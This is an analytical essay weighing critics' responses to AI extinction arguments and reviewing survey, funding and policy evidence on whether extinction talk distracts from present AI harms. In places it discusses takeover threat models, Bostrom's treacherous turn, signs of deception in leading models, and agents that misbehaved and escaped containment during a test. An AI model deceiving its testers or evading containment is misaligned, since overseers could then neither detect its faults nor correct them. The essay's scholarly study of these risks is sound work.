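The chapter in *AI Snake Oil* is easy to compare with chapter 6 of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, because both are in trade books by critics of AI hype. The *AI Snake Oil* chapter runs from page 150 to page 178, about 10 percent of the main text, and the *AI Con* chapter takes up about 13 percent.

Judging by the contents pages, Narayanan and Kapoor spend about five pages of their chapter on what experts think, twelve on how general AI has become and whether progress will speed up, four on rogue AI, and five on a proposed global ban and the alternative they prefer. More than half the chapter is therefore under headings about Häggström's premises. The book covers the AI community's culture of hype, companies' incentives and misleading news coverage in a later chapter.

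### How soon could people build it?

Most of the chapter is relevant to premise (1b), about timing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes its main arguments in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, an approving summary in Understanding AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe generality as a ladder rather than a division between "general" and "not general" AI. Each step makes it easier to give a computer a new task. The earliest machines did one job, such as tabulating a census. With general-purpose computers, people only had to write a new program, and with machine learning they only had to supply data and a suitable method of learning from it. Users of a language model only have to describe the task in plain English. Narayanan and Kapoor call AGI a "serious long-term possibility", but they think "we're not very high up on the ladder yet", and they admit they don't know how many steps are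 left.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that progress will suddenly take off once AI can do AI research, a possibility to which Häggström gives special weight. Programmers have been automating their own work for decades, starting with compilers, which translate readable code into the ones and zeros a machine runs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect progress to keep speeding up gradually. A supporter of (1b) could answer that a compiler still needs a programmer, and that progress may be very different once no step needs a person.

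Their other argument is about data. "Most human knowledge is tacit and cannot be codified," they write, so beyond a certain point a machine can improve only by dealing with people over long periods. Their example is self-driving cars, which needed two decades because nobody could safely let them learn from crashes, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, became better at chess than any human in a few hours. The obvious objection is that AI systems have improved very fast since 2024, though much of that improvement has been in fields such as mathematics, where a machine can practise without waiting for anybody.

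*AI as Normal Technology* adds a different argument about speed. It distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt those products, and it predicts that adoption will take decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who doesn't yet know that the patient is ill. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Even where little is at stake, people change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

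Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", so they are questioning the step from the premises to the conclusion rather than (1b). Their reason is that a machine that nobody has put in charge of anything is poorly placed to take over. In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to infer that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It is also doubtful that a power-seeking machine would wait for institutions such as hospitals to approve its use.

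### Does capability bring power?

Some versions of the extinction argument start with a premise about power. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Häggström's (1a) is only about skill at the relevant kinds of thinking, so he also has to assume that such skill would be enough to take over.

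*AI as Normal Technology* disputes that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor first object that nobody can place people, animals and machines on a single scale of intelligence. They then restate the worry without the word "intelligence", as the claim that increasingly capable AI systems may gain ever more power and people may lose control of them. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but dispute that power has to grow with them. They think AI safety researchers have given up on keeping power from capable machines and instead try to make powerful machines harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the machines' power, using methods that engineers already apply to other systems, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving a program access only to what it needs for its task.

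Narayanan and Kapoor also think (1a) makes the wrong comparison. Prehistoric people had much the same brains as modern people but little control over nature, because they lacked modern technology. AI is part of that technology, so a rogue AI would face people who have AI of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think the rogue AI would be more capable than those people. One reader of Understanding AI commented that this argument was about as convincing as the claim that a good guy with a gun will stop a bad one.

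They also made predictions that could be proved wrong, which is unusual in this debate. They wrote that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They warned against measuring persuasion by asking people to give money to charity, because people often do that willingly. The later finding that AI systems beat professional canvassers at fundraising therefore doesn't refute the prediction about persuasion, but it does make that prediction seem less likely to hold.

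### Would its goals be dangerous?

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the paperclip machine in response to premise (2), about the machine's goals. They imagine a robot ordered to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with unimportant ones, so they would have discovered its lack of common sense long before it could do much damage.

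The standard reply is Bostrom's treacherous turn, since a machine that was only pretending to be safe would pass those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They note that some leading models have already shown signs of it and that developers now test for it. They also think testers have advantages, because testers can look inside the system and use other AI systems to help. Both sides can find support in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents misbehaved during a test, which is when Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to discover the problem, but the test didn't contain them.

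Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. The DAIR statement does not explain its word "hypothetical" in this way. An asteroid is a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, and more research is unlikely to remove that uncertainty. Calling misalignment speculative is therefore a reason to research it, and does not imply that somebody made the danger up.

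### How a complaint about a word becomes an argument

Bender and Hanna's objection that AI has no precise definition did not refute any of the three premises. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, make a more careful objection of the same kind. They argue that "intelligence", like "health", is both a descriptive term and a term of approval, so anyone who defines AGI also decides what is worth valuing. Those who use OpenAI's definition value paid work. Those who use the coffee test, which asks a machine to make coffee in an ordinary American home, value physical skill, which some other definitions leave out.

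Many researchers define intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals may be, and this choice matters for claims about extinction. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this definition the instrumentality thesis, and say in a footnote that Bostrom calls it the orthogonality thesis. They suggest that the ability to tell which goals are worth pursuing could also count as intelligence, and ask whether people want machines that are "completely subservient" or machines that can disagree about goals.

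This is a concept objection, because a dangerous machine is still dangerous if people stop calling it intelligent. It even lends premise (2) some support, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that the usual definition leads researchers to build machines that can't question the goals they are given. It would be a reason to doubt (2) only if someone showed that a machine with this narrow skill alone couldn't take over.

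Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, had already tried to do so. They say explicitly that they aren't just complaining that the central terms are undefined or value-laden. In their reconstruction, the extinction argument has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning in between. In the first premise it is general intelligence like a person's, only more of it. In the second it is only skill at finding means to a given end. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

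1. A chess program with only the narrow skill is harmless, because it never considers anything except chess.
2. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it could win more games by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. It would have to step outside the game and ask what else was relevant.
3. A machine that can do that should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth killing people for.
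4. The orthogonality thesis holds only for the narrow skill, so it gives no reason to expect a dangerous machine to keep a terrible goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary future version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a system expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no reason why a machine capable of the first thought couldn't have the second.

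This is a premise argument about (2). The third step of Häggström's argument applies to any machine clever enough to take over, so the meaning of "intelligence" could still change between his premises even though they don't use the word. He replies that such a machine might understand morality and not care about it. Müller and Cannon had considered this possibility. They answer that it is a further premise that needs its own defence, since some philosophers, such as Kant, have held that a being that really understands what is right will also be moved to do it.

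*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a member of the effective altruist movement, makes a related complaint. It accuses writers on AI risk of a "switcheroo": Bostrom's arguments show that a very intelligent machine with hostile goals is possible in theory, but these writers treat them as showing that one is likely.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), the second of Blili-Hamelin's papers, could support an argument about timing in the same way. It describes six traps that the pursuit of AGI makes worse. One is bad science, because researchers with a vague goal make claims that nobody can refute and use tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. The paper recommends many specific goals in place of a single grand one. It doesn't discuss extinction, but it does make a claim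 about motives when it says that the vagueness of AGI lets interested parties attach utopian or dystopian qualities to it in support of their calls for power and resources.

*AI as Normal Technology* applies the same worry about vague goals to forecasts. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. This is weaker support for (1b) than it sounds, because the question defined parity by answers to exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with GPT-4 reportedly scoring in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, which they say is very little evidence of whether it could practise law. Forecasters have to choose something easy to measure to get an unambiguous answer, and it may have little to do with the machine people fear. Readers therefore have a reason to put less weight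 on such forecasts, though not, as Häggström would point out, to assume that the date is far off.

### What separates these texts from the others

| Text | Question it asks | Main labels | Premise it addresses | What it concludes about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, chapter 5 | Is advanced AI an existential threat? | Premise argument, remedies | Mostly (1b), also (1a) | Unlikely, in Lee's summary |
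| *AI as Normal Technology* | What if AI is like electricity or the internet? | Premise argument, remedies | (2), and the steps from capability to power and extinction | Speculative |
| Müller and Cannon | Is the standard argument sound? | Premise argument | (2) | No sound argument yet, but worth investigating |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024 | What do definitions of AGI take for granted? | Concept objection | None directly | Nothing |
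| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025 | Should AGI be the main goal of AI research? | Concept objection, hype claim | None directly | Nothing |

Neither discipline nor genre explains much about how these texts differ. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, but so are Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Müller and Cannon are philosophers, but so is Torres. *AI Snake Oil* and *The AI Con* are both trade books, and Müller and Cannon's paper and the TESCREAL paper both appeared in journals.

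Whether a text argues about the premises of extinction claims depends more on the question its author asks. Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI, and answered mostly with history. Blili-Hamelin's two papers are careful and scholarly and contain hardly anything about motives. They don't argue about the premises either, but this isn't evasion, because their questions are about definitions and research goals.

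*The AI Con* asks whether AI will take over the world, and its authors answer "no" with much less argument than Narayanan and Kapoor offer for a milder conclusion. This is probably because the two pairs differ in how seriously they take the idea. Bender thinks it is nonsense, so she has little reason to examine it premise by premise. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI may well come eventually, so they have to explain why it wouldn't be a catastrophe. Müller and Cannon end by saying that they could well be wrong and that the stakes justify investigating the risk. They thank Häggström for commenting on a draft. One of the two then posted the paper on the rationalist blog LessWrong under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, hoping that readers there would "catch things" the two had missed.

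The critics who argue most about the premises also reject the least of the argument, which may not be a coincidence. People who work through an argument tend to find parts they can't refute, and people who already have some respect for it are more willing to work through it. Five texts are too few to tell which of these matters more.

Narayanan and Kapoor also had a practical reason to argue that the danger from superintelligence is small. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few actors, because they think it would concentrate power and make society less resilient. They would rather spread the technology, but they acknowledge that this could be disastrous if uncontrollable superintelligence is a real possibility.

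*AI as Normal Technology* doesn't claim to have refuted the extinction argument. It says it is stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, that it hasn't tried to answer every counterargument, and that it leaves out military AI. It would therefore also fall short of a standard that required a complete refutation.

### Are they AI ethics critics?

Müller, *Unsocial Intelligence* and *AI Snake Oil* also have ties to AI ethics, although people who complain about "AI ethics critics" usually mean Bender, Gebru and Torres. Müller belongs to a university group for philosophy and ethics and wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the ethics of AI and robotics. *Unsocial Intelligence* appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society. *AI Snake Oil* has sections on how predictive software worsens inequality, on companies' use of artists' work, and on surveillance, all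 standard topics in AI ethics.

The two groups overlap. Margaret Mitchell signed the DAIR statement in 2023 and co-wrote the 2025 paper on AGI. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who objected when the pause letter cited her work, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Bender and Hanna on policymakers' excessive attention to existential risk, but also warn that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, may treat their target as more uniform than it is. Brennan made much the same objection from the other side.

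A defender of the complaint could reply that Narayanan and Kapoor are a separate camp. This has some support, since they describe their view as a paradigm that is still taking shape, and say that sceptics of catastrophic risk came together as a group only in 2024. But the paradigm can include people in AI ethics. In Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend recent work, a reviewer of the essay writes that the phrase "normal technology" can "contain multitudes", and mentions scholars of race who criticize biased AI.

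So "AI ethics critics" is an unfair name for a group that excludes these authors. It makes a complaint about particular texts sound like a finding about a field, and AI safety writers can then overlook the critics who are hardest to answer. Häggström avoids the worst of this by saying that AI ethicists "rarely" explain what is wrong with the argument, which allows for exceptions such as Müller.

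## Experiments and other data on whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Narayanan, one of the critics who argue about the premises, used to believe that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. When a large experiment on the question appeared in April 2025, he wrote publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. Other critics still make the claim. Researchers can test it, unlike most of what these critics say about motives.

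People who call extinction talk a distraction from present harms mean that it draws attention or money away from those harms, and that it doesn't deserve that attention or money. Surveys and funding records can test only the first part of this claim, because the second depends largely on whether the danger of extinction is real.

### Who is supposed to be distracted

The claim that extinction talk has drawn attention away from present harms has three versions. The first is that the public cares less about present harms after hearing about extinction. The second is that funders and universities move grants and research posts from present harms to extinction. The third is that extinction replaces present harms on lawmakers' agendas. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a government could devote a whole summit to extinction while its voters kept worrying about their jobs.

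When critics say extinction talk distracts from present harms, they mostly mean that it diverts money and lawmakers' attention. Buolamwini writes in *Unmasking AI* that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Whittaker complains that the ghost story of extinction hijacks attention from the problem regulation needs to solve, and the *Nature* editorial is also about regulation. Bender's plea to journalists is closer to a claim about the public's attention, but she also wants journalists to hold companies and governments to account.

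Some critics add that the distraction is deliberate. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru described talk of extinction in June 2023 as a diversion tactic by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. This claim about motive is separate from whether lawmakers are in fact distracted, since sincere talk of extinction could distract them and a deliberate attempt to do so could fail.

### The argument in premises

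Swoboda and colleagues put the distraction argument in numbered form, drawing on the *Nature* editorial, Gebru's remarks and a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad. Slightly shortened, it goes:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
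   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist one day.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harm AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from dealing with that harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument succeeds if they are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each proposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

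Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times as much as the year before. ChatGPT may be a simpler explanation for this growth than talk of extinction, since it made investors keener and also made more people afraid of AI. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives have also been prominent in policy on their industries, and they usually played risks down.

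Their evidence on (c) is weaker. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called his company's biased image generator "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took it offline, but an apology after a scandal shows little about which risks a company prefers to discuss when it has a choice. Their example for (d) is better. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

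Swoboda and colleagues also doubt premise 2, because attention isn't necessarily a fixed quantity, but they concede that there may be some distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias may want to spend time removing prejudice from the training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction.

They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported". That is a fair verdict on the evidence critics have offered. But Newsom's deepfake bills show only that present harms still got some attention, and critics can reply that those harms would have got more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, also has an interest in the conclusion, although anyone can check the reasoning.

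### Shares and amounts

Häggström explains how talk of extinction could either reduce or increase attention to AI ethics. If AI safety and AI ethics draw on a fixed pool of attention, more attention to one means less for the other. But a scare about extinction may make people more interested in the effects of AI generally, and some of that interest may go to AI ethics.

Suppose AI ethics has 80 out of 100 units of attention, and news about extinction cuts its share to 60 percent. If the total stays at 100, ethics loses 20 units. If the total rises above 133, ethics gets more attention than before, despite its smaller share. So critics who say extinction has taken over the conversation and defenders who say bias gets more coverage than ever may both be right.

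Häggström expected the two fields to accuse each other of stealing attention, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. One would expect this if AI ethics were losing attention, but also if people in the field thought the other subject was imaginary.

The closest example Häggström found on the safety side, apart from the occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky, was Hinton's statement that being replaced by digital intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to ...". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of maliciously cutting the quoted words when they cited Hinton's statement in the TESCREAL paper. He can't know that the cut was malicious, but the omission matters because without those words Hinton seems to be telling people to forget about present harms.

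### Headlines shown to 10,800 people

The experiments that prompted Narayanan's admission tested whether extinction talk distracts the public from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

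One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject across the groups.

In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In the second study they instead asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be, and in the third they asked all three questions. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

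| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
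| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large change. By convention, a change counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few would probably fall below 0.05 by chance.

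The headlines made participants think AI more capable of causing existential harm, so they evidently took in what they read. The only significant effect on their views of immediate harms was the opposite of distraction, since participants in the first study thought AI more capable of causing those harms too. In the third study, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

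One result in the second study does look like distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value just missed the threshold for significance. The fall didn't reappear in the larger third study, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that study's results. The earlier result may have been due to chance. It may also have been related to the British half of the sample, or to participants rating only one harm of each type instead of all of them.

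This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias and job losses. But a person can rate both dangers nine out of ten and still have time to write to her representative about only one. Participants also read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. And because Hoes and Gilardi chose what everyone read, the experiment couldn't detect what readers miss when a newspaper puts extinction on its front page and drops a story about faulty bail software.

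Hoes and Gilardi cite Bender and Hanna's *Scientific American* essay as a source of the distraction claim, but that essay is mostly about where regulators should direct their attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes words the finding more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, calls the distraction question contested. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says that whether extinction talk diverts funding, expertise and regulatory attention remains an open question.

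### Smaller studies of opinion

Daniel Friedrich ran a similar experiment in 2023, as a four-week project for a course on AI governance. He surveyed 82 students, and had some think about AI safety before answering questions about AI ethics, and others think about ethics before answering questions about safety. Neither order reduced concern about the second subject. Students who had thought about safety first were more supportive of policies against AI bias, and those who worried more about one subject tended to worry somewhat more about the other.

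The sample is too small to settle much. He seems to have made six comparisons, with three measures in each direction, and found one significant effect. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real effects, he would still have had about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one significant result. He did ask whether students supported research funding and policies, which is closer to what the critics mean, but their answers don't show where the money goes.

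Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained mobilization. They attribute this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth, and being unable to connect extinction with their own lives. People become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and his co-authors work for advocacy and campaign organizations, and they weren't testing for distraction. But if extinction can't hold the public's attention, warnings about it are unlikely to be distracting people from present harms.

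Experts probably have more influence than the public over where research money goes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 percent, followed by centralized power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. So no single area dominated experts' concerns after two years of publicity about extinction. However, a single survey can't show whether they used to worry more about present harms.

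### Grants and laws after the open letters

Häggström and Swoboda et al. both take their evidence about money and lawmakers from a December 2023 comparison by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to AI safety than to AI ethics. Grunewald looked at what had happened to AI ethics since that spring, when the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement put extinction in the news.

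His funding figures are the most concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

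So the worst fears about money hadn't come true by the end of 2023. But these figures are amounts, not shares, and ChatGPT had increased interest in AI, so the grants might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Ford was also unlikely to switch to funding work on extinction risk. If money was moving, it would more probably have come from technology donors, governments or universities, and none of these figures covers research posts. Gebru and Torres's example of Lesan AI doesn't provide the missing evidence, because bigger competitors, not fear of extinction, put off its investors.

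Grunewald also used Google search data and a simple statistical model to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected interest in other topics. He measured changes in standard deviations, which reflect how much searches for a topic normally vary. When interest in extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. He acknowledges that the model probably leaves out other causes, and copyright is a far broader subject than AI.

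Several critics, including Bender and Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster than before. This is limited evidence of interest in the harms they study, because Bender, for example, could have gained many of her new followers by arguing about extinction.

Price notes that talk of AI causing human extinction had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Grunewald found that American policy still addressed present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights.

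The British summit fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and Grunewald counts this as some evidence of crowding out. The organizers said existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, and compare the summit to a climate summit that focuses on global warming rather than habitat loss. A critic could reply that governments often avoid dealing with an issue by leaving it to another process.

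*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper on global AI governance, reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out. The paper also argues that when rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they encourage investment in the digital economy at the expense of people in the global South. This claim can't be tested with data on American grants and bills.

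Narayanan thinks the claim that extinction talk distracts lawmakers has also failed, because the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they have been unwilling to work together. He is well placed to judge, but this is his impression, not a measurement. A proper test would count hearings, bills, grants and job advertisements on extinction and on present harms before and after the spring of 2023, and compare governments and funders that took up extinction with those that didn't.

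### A testable claim that nobody had tested

In 2023, the critics stated as fact that extinction talk distracts from present harms, though hardly anyone had measured whether it does. Häggström rightly calls their certainty premature. Those who now treat the claim as refuted also go too far, since the best experiment tests the version that the critics rely on least. In 2024, Häggström wrote that the question "remains unanswered". The abstract of the 2026 book version of his essay says that the perceived conflict over attention is "based mostly on misunderstandings", which is more than his evidence shows.

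Bender's own standard for the burden of proof requires her and her co-authors to give some evidence that talk of extinction distracts anyone. Ordinary evidence would do, because the claim is quite plausible. A few examples of legislators dropping a bill or a university closing a post would be a good start. She was still making the charge in 2026, a year after Hoes and Gilardi published their results, and by then she could at least have said whom she thought the companies were distracting.

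A critic who says that extinction talk distracts from present harms is making a claim about its effects. She is attacking someone's character only if she adds that the distraction is deliberate. Her claim could be true, but it isn't an argument against the premises of the case for extinction risk. Grunewald regrets the whole debate about distraction, because he thinks the two sides would stop arguing about attention if they agreed on how big the risks are. Suppose a critic proved that a legislature had shelved a ban on police facial recognition to make time for hearings on extinction. She would have a real grievance, but she would still have to explain why the hearings weren't worth the time.
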